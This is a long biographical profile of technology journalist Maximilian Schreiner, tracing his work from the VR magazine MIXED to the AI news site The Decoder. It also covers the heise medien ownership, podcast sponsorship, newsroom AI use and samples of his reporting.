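# Maximilian Schreiner's career in technology journalism, from MIXED to The Decoder

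## Schreiner's present post and the publications he has worked for

Maximilian Schreiner is a German technology journalist and the managing editor of The Decoder, a news site about artificial intelligence (AI) that appears in German and English. He came to it from MIXED, a German online magazine on virtual reality and other new technology, which closed in June 2025. DEEP CONTENT, which published both titles, has belonged since January 2024 to heise medien, a technology publisher in Hannover whose titles include the computer magazine c't and the news portal heise online.

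Nearly all the public information about Schreiner's post comes from his employer, in staff profiles, "about" pages and material for advertisers. Such pages are reliable on job titles, because the company assigns the titles, but they are a poor guide to how someone got the job.

### Managing editor of The Decoder

In October 2026, The Decoder's *About us* page listed Schreiner as managing editor, with "close to a decade" of AI coverage behind him. He covers new models and tools and their effects on businesses, media and society. He also writes for professionals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland at heise KI PRO, a paid information service on AI for businesses. According to the profile, he has a background in philosophy and is motivated by the question of whether machines can think or are only getting better at faking it.

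In an older, one-sentence profile, The Decoder called him "Max", gave him the same title, and said he uses his philosophical background to explore consciousness and whether machines think or pretend to. It didn't mention his years of experience or heise KI PRO. The same sentence appeared on his author page, The Decoder's *Maximilian Schreiner*, above a news item on Apple's decision to pause its AI summaries of news stories. Apple did that in January 2025, so the short profile was still in use then, and the longer one must have replaced it within the next 21 months.

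The short profile was entirely about philosophy. In the longer one, philosophy comes last, after his experience and his work for business readers. His interests may have shifted, but a simpler explanation is that the group now sells his expertise through a subscription service, whose buyers want to know how long he has worked in the field.

"Close to a decade" before October 2026 is about 2017. The Decoder was founded years after that, so the figure must include Schreiner's work elsewhere, but the profile doesn't give a starting point. Neither profile includes the date he joined The Decoder, his earlier posts, or any degree, so "a background in philosophy" could mean a doctorate or a few semesters.

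Matthias Bastian, who holds the other senior title at the site, is its co-founder and publisher, according to the staff list and his author page, The Decoder's *Matthias Bastian*. A publisher is responsible for a publication as a business and as a title, while a managing editor runs its daily work. The division is not strict, since Bastian also writes news. His author page includes items on Microsoft's hiring of Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and on a US regulator's inquiry into Reddit's licensing of user posts for AI training. The Decoder does not name his fellow founder or founders, and neither profile of Schreiner describes him as a founder.

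The newsroom that Schreiner manages is small. The current staff page lists twelve people, at least two of whom are freelancers according to their profiles. In *Das bringt generative KI wirklich*, a set of slides from about January 2025, Scheurenbrand and Danneberg, who both worked for DEEP CONTENT, put the combined staff of The Decoder and MIXED at three and a half permanent editors and one freelancer. They counted 240 articles and translations a month at The Decoder and 218 at MIXED, or roughly a hundred per person.

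That number probably includes stories twice if they ran in both German and English. The presenters were also demonstrating heise I/O, the group's in-house tool for writing with AI models, and may have counted only the pieces on which editors had used it. Even if the true figure is much lower, a managing editor in such a newsroom oversees a very high output with a handful of colleagues.

### MIXED

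MIXED began in 2015 as what its staff later called "a small German VR blog". XR Industry People Navigation Network's *MIXED* (2023), an entry in a website directory, reproduces their description. Virtual reality (VR) replaces what the user sees with a computer-made scene. The blog later expanded to cover AI and augmented reality, which adds computer images to the user's real view.

*Mixed.de*, the magazine's entry on the site of the technology community 1E9, says that MIXED had reported on all three subjects since early 2015 and was Germany's first and most widely read online magazine in its field. The earlier account gives the same year but differs on whether MIXED covered AI from the beginning. That more modest account is more believable, if only because a magazine has little reason to understate its origins.

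MIXED was a magazine about headsets, but it covered AI regularly because its staff saw both subjects as part of the question of which interface between people and computers would follow the PC and the smartphone. Headsets were one candidate, and software that could understand its user was another. On the English-language site, AI was a main section beside virtual and augmented reality, with its own headings for research, applications and society, as the menu of MIXED's *Podcast* page shows. A journalist at MIXED could specialise in AI without changing employer.

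MIXED launched that English edition at the end of 2021. The podcast page also has a February 2022 weekly recap under Bastian's name, so The Decoder's publisher was still producing material for MIXED then.

### A second title for AI

The Decoder's founding date is less certain than that of MIXED. A copy of its LinkedIn profile gives the year as 2022, but neither version of the site's "about" page has a date, and no founder's announcement has been found to confirm it. The year is plausible because DEEP MINDS, an AI interview podcast that the company later sold as part of The Decoder's offer, started in December 2021.

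It is also a matter of inference why the company created a separate site when MIXED already had an AI section. The best clue is how the company described each title's readers. It described MIXED's as technology enthusiasts, well disposed to new devices and open to argument about them. The Decoder's *Media-Kit 2024* (2024), a German brochure for advertisers, lists its target readers as innovation managers, researchers, people in politics, marketing specialists and other journalists. Such people read about AI for their work, and advertisers who want to reach them would have had little use for a page of VR games and headset reviews. A commercial motive would fit the site's older description of itself as a "publishing, knowledge, and business platform", though the founders may also have had an editorial motive.

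According to the brochure, The Decoder had 5.5 million page views a year and 2,000 newsletter subscribers in 2024. Although its publisher and origins were German, the English site had 3.5 million of those page views and the German one 2 million.

### The end of MIXED

MIXED stopped on June 1, 2025. It announced the decision under the heading "What happens next with MIXED". In a closure notice that a reader reposted on the forum rblind.com, MIXED counted more than 17,000 articles over ten years, and over 5,000 on the English edition. It blamed changes to Google's search engine over the previous two years, which had made it hard for small publications to stay visible and cover their costs. It also cited growing competition for readers' attention, which the staff expected AI to make worse, and said public interest in virtual and augmented reality had not grown enough to compensate.

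A day later, *The XR Week Peek (2025.06.02)* (2025), by a blogger who covers the same industry, gave much the same account of Google. It added that AI chatbots pass on what reporters write without sending anyone to their sites, that young people prefer video, and that VR companies have little money to spend on online magazines. The blogger was sympathetic and also had falling traffic, so the post is not independent evidence about MIXED's finances. MIXED published no figures for income or losses.

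The company may have decided late to give up MIXED, its virtual reality publication. Scheurenbrand and Danneberg's slides from about January 2025 still listed plans for AI-supported reader communities for both MIXED and The Decoder. Five months later, the company had given up MIXED and kept The Decoder, its AI publication.

Two MIXED editors, neither of them Schreiner, moved to heise online to continue reporting on virtual and augmented reality. One was Josef Erl, MIXED's former editor-in-chief. Erl now describes himself on the *About us* page of the games site SPACE4GAMES as a freelance journalist who runs the site more or less alone, with technical support from DEEP CONTENT. MIXED's old articles stayed online after it closed, which helps anyone tracing Schreiner's earlier work.

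### heise medien and the claim of independence

In its closing notice, MIXED counted itself among the "small, independent publishers". According to The Decoder, the company behind MIXED had by then been part of heise medien for 17 months. The editors who went to heise online were moving to another newsroom in the same group, but readers could not have learned this from the notice. The closure looks more like a publisher merging its coverage of a weak subject into a bigger title than a small firm going under, though the money problems may have been real.

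The buyer, heise medien, publishes more than 100 magazine issues a year, according to *Media with character*, its page for advertisers. The Decoder calls it Europe's largest tech publisher. heise medien had bought a digital title before DEEP CONTENT. In January 2022, it notified the Austrian Federal Competition Authority that it was taking over all of yeebase media, the operator of the technology site t3n, according to the authority's *Merger Notification* (2022).

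The Decoder is the only source for the January 2024 date, but other documents support the purchase itself. The site's current contact address, Karl-Wiechert-Allee 10 in Hannover, is the one the Austrian authority recorded for heise medien. The older "about" page gave an address in Frankfurt, and the 2024 advertising brochure, which does not mention heise, gave one in Leipzig. By the time of the slides, The Decoder and MIXED were listed among the group's specialist newsrooms, and a piece of DEEP CONTENT's software had been renamed from DC I/O to heise I/O. The software may have been one reason for the purchase. The Decoder has not published the price or the size of heise medien's stake, and describes the arrangement only with the words "part of".

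The purchase changed what The Decoder could claim about itself. On its older page, The Decoder described its newsroom as "not tied to individual companies, a major publisher or the AI industry". On the current page, it describes itself as "an editorially independent publication" of a company that belongs to heise medien. The older wording was partly a claim about ownership, which readers could check in a company register. Editorial independence means that the owner leaves coverage decisions to the journalists, and outsiders can hardly verify that from a statement on a website.

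That sentence is reasonable but not conclusive evidence that the older page dates from before January 2024, because the site was slow to revise its texts. The short profile of Schreiner on the same page was still in use at least a year after the purchase.

The Decoder shares a news format called KI-Update with heise online, and Schreiner works for both The Decoder and heise KI PRO. These ties between the newsroom and its owner are not evidence that anyone at heise medien has interfered with an article. But they mean that The Decoder's independence now depends on how the group behaves, whereas it used to come from having no large owner.

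Advertisers are the other possible source of pressure. The Decoder is funded by advertisements, sponsored posts and contributions from readers. On the older page it asked readers to contribute through Patreon, PayPal or bank transfer, and it now asks for a monthly subscription. In both versions it promises to mark advertising as such and states that there is "no overlap between sponsorships and editorial content".

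The 2024 brochure makes that statement hard to accept as written. In it, The Decoder sold sponsored posts for €999 to €2,999, plus €499 for publication in English, and told customers that these posts would appear on an equal footing with editorial articles. The editorial team would check every post, and in some packages The Decoder's own editors would write it, with a round of feedback. The brochure does not name these editors or connect Schreiner with any particular post. Every sponsored post may well have been labelled, but editorial and advertising work still overlap somewhat when editors write for paying customers.

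## From MIXED to artificial intelligence coverage, 2019 to 2023

The oldest article under Schreiner's name in The Decoder's section on AI research is from September 10, 2018, about four years before the site seems to have started. At least four more are dated between then and August 2020. Dated articles are better evidence of what he was working on and when than staff profiles are, but they show little about his employer or duties.

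The dates look genuine, because the articles cover news from the preceding days or weeks. One from July 16, 2019 includes a Twitter post from July 11, and one from March 8, 2020 is about a February 20 announcement. But the English wording probably came later. In *The chatbot dilemma*, the 2018 article on The Decoder, Schreiner illustrates machine language with a binary version of "hello" that actually spells the German "Hallo". Further down, a German picture caption still appears beside its English translation.

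The 2018 article on AI was probably first published on MIXED, but this is unproven because no German original has turned up on the site. A German article from that year would fit MIXED, which had no English edition until the end of 2021. The Decoder, founded in 2022, now sells subscribers access to a "full ten-year archive", so it must have taken over older material, most likely from MIXED, which has the same publisher. If the article did run on MIXED, the "close to a decade" of AI coverage in Schreiner's current profile includes his years there.

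### Articles on AI research, 2018 to 2020

*The chatbot dilemma* is an introduction to machine ethics, the study of whether and how machines can follow moral rules. Schreiner's example from the news was Duplex, a Google program that spoke with "ums" and pauses, so that people could take it for a human. After protests, Google made it identify itself as software at the start of a conversation. This did not impress Schreiner, who wrote that scholars had debated such questions for years and that Google could have followed existing rules, but that doing so would have spoiled the effect.

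He then interviewed Oliver Bendel, a machine ethicist at a Swiss business school whose research had produced three chatbots. Goodbot, from 2013, detected emotions in what users typed and responded to them. Liebot, from 2016, lied systematically, because Bendel wanted to show that a machine could. Bestbot added a camera so that it could ask users about their feelings if their faces didn't match their typed words, and after several steps it could display an emergency phone number. The researchers had written twelve rules for Bestbot, such as making clear that it was a machine and never lying on purpose, but had not yet implemented two of them.

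In the interview, Bendel objected to his own machine. Bestbot relied on face and emotion recognition to notice that someone was sad, and the same technology can be used to identify people and keep them under surveillance. Bestbot asked for consent and let users delete their data, but Bendel doubted that a large company would do the same. He also warned that users of such a chatbot couldn't know who was operating it. Schreiner concluded that moral machines require moral developers. That seems a little too simple, since Bendel's warning also covers technology that well-meaning people develop and others later exploit.

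The Decoder's *Why Facebook's poker AI is a big step for artificial intelligence*, from July 2019, is more technical. It covers Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University that beat five professional players at once in no-limit Texas hold'em. Schreiner explained why extra players make the problem much harder. Against a single opponent, a program can look for a Nash equilibrium, which in such a game is a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each option at random with equal probability. With several opponents who all adapt to one another and hide their cards, there are too many possibilities to work out an optimal strategy.

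Pluribus instead combined a general plan for the start of each round, which it had developed by playing against itself, with a search algorithm that it used during play. The algorithm compared up to four strategies and picked the one with the best expected result. To avoid giving its cards away, the program also calculated what it would do with other hands and chose a compromise. It reached the level of average players after about seven hours of training and that of professionals after 20.

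Training Pluribus took eight days on one server and cost about $150, whereas Schreiner put the cost of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, at probably several million. He took this as a sign that researchers without large data centers could still contribute to progress. The large language models of the following years used ever more computing power, but Pluribus was an exception when he wrote about it. He also pointed out that it could play only poker and would need more development for the uses its makers had in mind, such as fraud analysis and cybersecurity.

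Both articles discuss deception. Bendel had built a chatbot to lie, and Pluribus, in Schreiner's words, had learned "to deal with liars - and to lie itself". This is close to the question in his later staff profiles, whether machines think or only pretend to, so his interest in philosophy already showed in his reporting. His article "Why an artificial intelligence must go to school" followed in September 2019.

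In 2020 he wrote twice about military uses of AI. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*, from March, is about Joe Redmon, the American developer of YOLO ("You only look once"), an open-source program that recognizes objects in images in real time without a supercomputer. Redmon had announced that he was giving up computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and the threat to privacy.

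Schreiner traced the decision to a 2018 paper in which Redmon had joked bitterly about the work that Google, Facebook and the military were funding. He also connected it with a new rule at the AI conference NeurIPS, which required authors to discuss the possible consequences of their research. He reported that other researchers had reacted with sympathy, but that some thought the field would carry on regardless and needed people with Redmon's scruples. Schreiner didn't name these researchers, so readers can't tell how common either opinion was. Redmon's *The Real AI Alignment Problem* (2026), a talk at a workshop on AI and peace, came out of his thinking after he left the field.

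The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, from August 2020, covers a contest held by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Several companies entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters, armed only with a forward-facing gun so that they had to fight at close range. Heron Systems won with a program that had learned entirely by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The program had repeatedly fought more than 100 other AI pilots, which the company had trained with different goals and designs so that it wouldn't specialize in a single type of opponent. It then beat an Air Force pilot in all five rounds.

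The headline is less precise than the article. Only one pilot lost, and Schreiner explained that the pilot was at a clear disadvantage. The program received the enemy aircraft's position and speed directly, while the pilot had to find it by eye in a low-resolution VR headset. Heron Systems' own developers didn't know whether an AI could win under real conditions. Flight tests have since provided much of the answer. An AI agent has flown a real fighter jet in a dogfight, and in July 2026 the Air Force was testing another aircraft, a converted F-16, under AI control, according to DARPA (2026).

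That headset is the closest Schreiner's known articles come to MIXED's main subject. No article by him on virtual or augmented reality has turned up, nor has any page of MIXED that names him. He may still have written about headsets, but The Decoder, as a site about AI, would have had little reason to take over those articles, so its archive is a biased sample of his earlier work. The available evidence suggests that he reported on AI at a magazine about virtual reality and mostly kept the same subject when he moved to The Decoder.

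### "Max and Matthias" on MIXEDCAST

The podcasts are the other source for these years. MIXED's weekly podcast, MIXEDCAST, covered virtual reality, augmented reality and AI. It had run since 2016 with a rotating team and changing topics, according to *Our Podcast*, a page by one of its hosts. The episode notes in *MIXEDCAST*, an entry in a podcast directory, also show different hosts for different topics. "Christian and Ben" presented the review of virtual reality in 2023, and "Max and Matthias" presented the review of AI in 2021.

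Max and Matthias are almost certainly Schreiner and Matthias Bastian, now The Decoder's publisher. The Decoder called Schreiner "Max" in his older profile, and the same company ran the podcasts and both publications. But the episode notes give only first names, and no page with the presenters' full names has been found.

Their review, MIXEDCAST #280, appeared on January 5, 2022 and lasted 70 minutes. They discussed multimodal AI (systems that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images), progress towards more general AI, the state of deepfakes and the use of AI in science. They ended with about 14 minutes of predictions for 2022. The episode notes linked to an article on MIXED's site about the six most important AI developments of the year.

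About five minutes of the episode went to a topic headed "Super-KI - das Ende einer Alibi-Debatte?", or "Super AI: the end of an alibi debate?" An alibi debate is one that people hold for show, often to avoid a more awkward one. The heading suggests that the presenters saw earlier arguments about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, in this way and were asking whether that was about to change. They may have meant that people were losing interest in the debate, or that technical progress had made it serious. The notes don't give their answer, so the heading is poor evidence that either of them dismissed the risk.

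### DEEP MINDS and its guests

By then, Max and Matthias already had a podcast dedicated to AI. DEEP MINDS began on December 8, 2021 as a series of long interviews, also available as video, and they promised to ask "simple and hard questions" about technology, research and the future. MIXED put the first episode into the MIXEDCAST feed and asked listeners to subscribe to the new series separately. MIXEDCAST still covered AI, and half of episode #276, released the day after DEEP MINDS began, was about recommendation algorithms that might polarize their users to get more clicks.

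The first guest was Tim Rocktäschel, then a researcher at Facebook's AI laboratory in London and an associate professor at University College London. The presenters started with basics, such as the difference between supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns without labels. They asked what a reward is for an AI system and how its learning differs from a human's.

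The second half was mostly about games, especially NetHack, a notoriously hard video game from 1987. NetHack generates its levels at random, so a program can't rely on memorizing one route and has to handle new situations. Rocktäschel, who was involved in a NetHack competition for AI systems, explained why such an old game could advance reinforcement learning and perhaps bring AI a step closer to common sense. MIXED had already published an article on the competition, an example of how technical its AI coverage could be.

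An episode on AI and work was out by December 23. The third episode, on January 12, 2022, featured the philosopher of technology Vincent C. Müller and best matches Schreiner's stated interests. For most of the first hour, the presenters asked about philosophy's contribution to AI research, the influence of business on science, the pressure to regulate AI, and jobs. They asked what to tell a taxi driver who fears being replaced by self-driving cars, whether talk of cooperation between people and AI glossed over job losses, and whether Müller feared for his own job.

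The presenters spent about 30 of the remaining 45 minutes on minds and machines. They asked Müller what thinking was, whether AI was really intelligent, and whether a simple if-then rule would count as intelligent too. The last question is a good test of any definition of intelligence, because someone who calls a chess program intelligent for picking suitable responses has to explain why a thermostat isn't, or accept that it is, to a very small degree. They then turned to the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences, and to whether it makes sense to ask about artificial consciousness at all. The notes contain only the questions, so they show what the presenters were curious about but not what Schreiner himself believed.

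For the later episodes, *DEEP MINDS*, a directory entry for the series, has titles, dates and lengths but no guests:

| Episode | Date | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | November 8, 2022 | Regulating AI | 91 minutes |
| 13 | December 13, 2022 | AI in Germany and the German AI company Aleph Alpha | 117 minutes |
| 14 | February 5, 2023 | AI in the military | 99 minutes |
| 15 | May 14, 2023 | AI in robotics | 96 minutes |
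| 16 | August 5, 2023 | AI at BWI and the German armed forces | 87 minutes |

Judging by their titles, which are only a rough guide to conversations of this length, these episodes have more to do with government and industry than the first and third. The series was also slowing down. Episodes came about once a month for most of 2022, but almost three months passed between the last two. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 may be part of the reason, since it gave a small AI newsroom far more news to cover. The presenters may also have had trouble finding guests or sponsors.

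### The armed forces' IT company as sponsor and subject

BWI, the subject of episode 16, is the IT company of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, and had sponsored DEEP MINDS from the beginning. The presenters disclosed the sponsorship in the notes to the first and third episodes, where they thanked BWI and Borlabs, the maker of a plug-in for website cookie notices. They also set aside two and a half minutes near the start of the third episode for their sponsors.

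One paragraph in the same notes reads like BWI's own advertising. It describes the company as a reliable partner of the armed forces, mentions its use of AI for military situation reports and server management, and ends with links to its blog and job openings. Less than two years earlier, Schreiner had reported Redmon's sarcasm about military money in AI research without endorsing it. Schreiner may have had no say in the choice of sponsors.

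Episode 16 is a harder case because its subject for 87 minutes is BWI, which had sponsored the series. Listeners need to know whether BWI paid for the episode or influenced the questions. The presenters may have explained this at the start, or BWI may have stopped sponsoring the series by August 2023, but the title alone isn't enough to tell. Episode 14, on AI in the military, raises a similar but weaker concern, because BWI had a commercial interest in the subject even if nobody from the company took part.

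### When Schreiner moved to The Decoder

Schreiner most likely moved from MIXED to The Decoder in 2022. In January, assuming that he is the presenter called Max, he was still hosting MIXED's podcast and referring listeners to MIXED's articles. The notes to episode 9 of DEEP MINDS also linked to MIXED's site, while those to episode 13, in December 2022, linked to The Decoder's. If the episodes between January and November were evenly spaced, the ninth appeared around the end of July. DEEP MINDS would then have moved to The Decoder in the second half of the year, which is consistent with the founding year on The Decoder's LinkedIn profile.

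This dates the podcast better than it dates Schreiner's job. He could have written for The Decoder for months before anyone updated the links, or worked for both publications for a while, as Bastian seems to have done in early 2022. DEEP CONTENT published both, so he may not have needed a new contract.

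## Editing and writing at The Decoder since 2022

Most of Schreiner's known articles for The Decoder are short news items, many only a paragraph long. Bylines don't show which stories he assigns, rewrites or turns down as managing editor.

Schreiner (2025) published at least ten articles in the first five days of 2025, including one on New Year's Day and five over the weekend. Nine were in the site's research section, on topics including a Google method for training AI models with the help of smaller "teacher" models and a Microsoft model that could perform some tasks in Word. The other was about Nvidia's acquisitions.

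By late summer that year, Schreiner was writing about products and business: a WordPress prototype that builds parts of websites from text prompts, Abu Dhabi company G42's search for alternatives to Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI's plans for a data center in India. The two samples are too small to show a lasting change, and in such a small newsroom he probably covers whatever news comes in.

Schreiner occasionally covers news close to MIXED's old subject. In an undated item, he reported on a plug-in for streaming volumetric video inside a game engine. Volumetric video is a three-dimensional recording that viewers can look at from different angles. It requires a great deal of data, and the developers had cut the amount by a factor of 15.

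### Three examples of his reporting

In October 2023, Schreiner wrote *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program* for The Decoder, summarizing AI researcher François Chollet's theory about why the wording of a prompt affects a language model's output so much.

A language model represents words as vectors, or lists of numbers. Chollet suggests that a model, as a by-product of compressing huge amounts of human writing, also learns millions of "vector programs", functions that turn some vectors into others. Writing a prompt is then a kind of search through these programs. One part of the prompt, the "program key", selects a program, and the rest supplies its "arguments", the material it works on. In a request to translate a letter into French, for example, "translate" would be the key, and the letter and the language would be the arguments. A different wording may select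 a different program, so it makes sense to try several.

Chollet expected this search to remain important but thought software could do it for the user. Schreiner added that DeepMind was also exploring automated prompting. That supports Chollet's forecast but not his theory of what happens inside the model, because software could find better prompts by trial and error whether or not vector programs exist.

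Schreiner's source was an October 3 post on X. Chollet published an essay on the same idea six days later. Schreiner didn't mention it and had probably moved on to other stories by then. His readers got the theory early, but in one paragraph, without an example or an objection.

In an earlier Decoder article from July 2023, *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI's trust and safety head steps down*, Schreiner reported that Dave Willner was moving to an advisory role after a year and a half in the post. He quoted Willner as saying that the job was too intense to combine with bringing up young children. Schreiner called the timing critical because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and other technology executives were meeting with the White House to discuss safety and transparency.

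The headline suggests that Willner's departure was connected to concerns about AI safety, but only the timing links the two, and nothing in the item contradicts his explanation. Trust and safety teams also deal mainly with the misuse of products, such as fraud and harassment, rather than with keeping a powerful AI system under human control. Schreiner didn't report who would run the team next. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, took over temporarily, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI’s Head of Trust and Safety, Dave Willner, steps down* (2023).

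The third example, on AI errors in journalism, is Schreiner's January 2025 item *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. Apple had been using AI to summarize news alerts, and its summary of one BBC story falsely stated that the suspect in the killing of an American insurance executive had taken his own life. Schreiner explained that a test version of Apple's software switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps. In other apps, it put them in italics, warned that they might contain mistakes, and let users turn them off from the lock screen.

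Schreiner left out how slowly Apple had reacted. The BBC complained in December but got no answer until January, when Apple promised only to make the role of AI clearer, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The BBC was a party to the dispute, but other media outlets and press groups had also urged Apple to pull back. Schreiner also made a small error in describing the victim as the head of UnitedHealth Group, when the man ran only its insurance business, UnitedHealthcare.

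### Reporting and opinion

Schreiner's own judgments in these items are brief and mostly about the quality of a product or survey. For example, he found the first songs from ElevenLabs' music generator roughly as good as those of its competitors.

In October 2023, Schreiner reported on a survey in which nearly 70% of Canadian employees had used ChatGPT at work, although only 4% of Canadian businesses used AI. He warned that 600 people "isn't a lot for a study like this", but thought the result matched a wider trend. A random sample of 600 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which hardly matters when the figure is 70%. How GetApp, the company behind the survey, chose its respondents matters more, but Schreiner didn't discuss that. His evidence for the trend included an OpenAI forecast of how many American workers language models would affect, which doesn't measure how many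 people were using them.

In other items, Schreiner reported a company's claim alongside its critics' without assessing either. In July 2023, he covered Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to British shops. A store manager enters a thief's picture, and the system raises an alert if the person returns. Critics said the technology often makes mistakes, while the founder claimed an accuracy of 99.85%. Both could be right. If the founder meant that the system judges 99.85% of faces correctly, it would still misjudge 15 of every 10,000 customers, and a busy chain has far more customers than that. Schreiner credited CNN for the story but didn't ask what the percentage measured.

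None of this amounts to a position on AI risk or on whether machines think. The Decoder labels opinion pieces "commentary", but none by Schreiner has turned up, nor has any interview or talk in which he answers either question. His clearest opinion on AI is still the one from 2018, that moral machines require moral developers.

No 2026 article of his on machine consciousness, human oversight or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) has turned up either. That is weak evidence that he wrote none, because only subscribers now have full access to The Decoder's articles and archive. The closest items are from January 2025. One of the ten headlines from the first days of that month is about a Meta study in which the language models of the time failed complex tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Another item covers three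 Nvidia programs that check a chatbot's answers for harmful content, keep it on approved subjects and block attempts to get around its restrictions. In both cases he was reporting what a company had found or announced.

The Decoder has also covered machine consciousness more directly, in an article on language models that report subjective experiences, but nothing connects that article with Schreiner. The article describes an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic inserted artificial "thoughts", such as the idea of betrayal, into the internal activity of the model Claude Opus 4.1. The model recognized them about 20% of the time. Anthropic called this a basic form of introspection but did not call it consciousness.

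### How the newsroom uses AI

The wording of Schreiner's articles may not be entirely his. According to The Decoder's *Review and ethics guidelines*, a language model sometimes writes the first draft and an editor reworks it. In other cases, the editor writes the piece and uses AI to help edit it. The staff also use AI to translate, search their own archive for background, and work through long documents and transcripts. They do much of this in heise I/O.

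The Decoder labels AI-generated illustrations with the name of the tool but has no such rule for text. According to its guidelines, whether a piece "was written with or without AI doesn't matter to us", as long as it is useful to readers. So readers can't tell which of Schreiner's items began as AI drafts. The slogan in the site's subscription offer, "Curated by humans", leaves open whether humans wrote the text.

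In return, The Decoder holds the person named on an article responsible for everything in it. "So we don't have AI mistakes at THE DECODER, just human ones," it writes in its guidelines. This rule gives editors a good reason to check drafts, but assigning responsibility doesn't correct an invented detail. The safeguard against such errors is The Decoder's promise that an editor will review and fact-check every piece before publication. Apple's summaries had no such check, and a critic quoted by the BBC said companies had no other systematic way to rule out invented facts.

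The guidelines also say that editors "always go back to the original source" and cross-check against others where possible. "Always" is too strong, since Schreiner's item on G42's chip talks relied on an anonymous person who had spoken to the news site Semafor, and he presumably couldn't reach that person himself. He named Semafor, as is normal for this kind of news. The Decoder also promises to correct any errors it finds and add a note.

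In its guidelines, The Decoder promises a strict separation between advertising and editorial content, with "no exceptions". But clients may write sponsored posts "in consultation with a senior editor", and the guidelines don't name the editors involved. This policy is still stricter than the 2024 advertising brochure, in which The Decoder offered to have its own editors write some of the posts. The guidelines are probably the later document, since they use the name heise I/O and the brochure predates any sign of the heise brand at The Decoder.

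### Output per editor

The company's own figures suggest that editors have little time for careful checking. Scheurenbrand and Danneberg counted 458 articles and translations a month at The Decoder and MIXED together, or about 102 for each of the 4.5 editorial posts. With 21 working days in a month, each editor would finish almost five a day, or one every 100 minutes, including research and fact-checking.

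The pace is less extreme if a story and its translation count as one. If every story had appeared in both German and English, there would have been 229 stories a month, about 51 per position. An editor would have had a little over three hours for each story and its translation, which is tight but possible for short news. Schreiner's ten English articles in five days are close to this lower rate, although that was a holiday week and may not be typical.

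Scheurenbrand and Danneberg gave no figure from before the newsrooms had heise I/O, so nobody can tell how much the tool increased their output. Their estimate of the time saved across heise is weaker still. They reported that staff had run 11,500 prompts in the year to September 2024 and saved 2,875 hours, which is exactly 15 minutes per prompt. A measured average is unlikely to be so round, so they probably multiplied the number of prompts by an assumed saving.

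The presenters told their audience that AI was a tool, not a machine for lazy people, and that "responsibility has a name", a principle also found in The Decoder's guidelines. The newsroom also says AI lets it provide more in-depth coverage on its budget. That may be true of "AI Radar", its in-depth report for subscribers, published six times a year, but AI is more likely to have increased the speed and volume of Schreiner's short items.

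### heise KI PRO

Scheurenbrand and Danneberg gave their presentation for heise KI PRO, which Danneberg ran. A year's subscription included:

- 12 long articles, each with a webinar
- 12 talks on current subjects
- 24 newsletters
- a members' forum with an archive and direct contact with the editors
- access to the company's AI tool, with regular consulting sessions
- a subscription to heise online and the group's magazines, such as c't and iX

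The long articles are practical guides for managers. By January 2025, the library had eight of them, totaling 264 pages. The longest, at 92 pages, reviewed 36 generative AI tools. Others covered copyright, the EU's AI Act and how to write a company AI policy, the last with a checklist and templates. Speakers could also give their opinions in the talks. In a November 2024 talk, Matthias Palzkill, head of research and development at the technology consultancy VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik, called the German focus on data protection and legal compliance almost obsessive and a danger to the country's economy.

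The Decoder and KI PRO support each other commercially. The Decoder offers its subscribers up to 25% off KI PRO's online events, and KI PRO used The Decoder's newsroom as a case study for a tool it provides to its subscribers. Schreiner therefore reports on AI products for a company that also sells one. The Decoder has reason to disclose the connection whenever it writes about competing tools for writers and editors, though none of Schreiner's known articles is about such a product.

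His role at KI PRO is unclear. The only source is his current profile, in which The Decoder credits him with making AI accessible to professionals in a "clear, critical, and practical" way. That could mean writing the long articles, presenting webinars or answering subscribers' questions. The slides from about January 2025 don't mention him, so he may have joined the service later or already been contributing without a named role.
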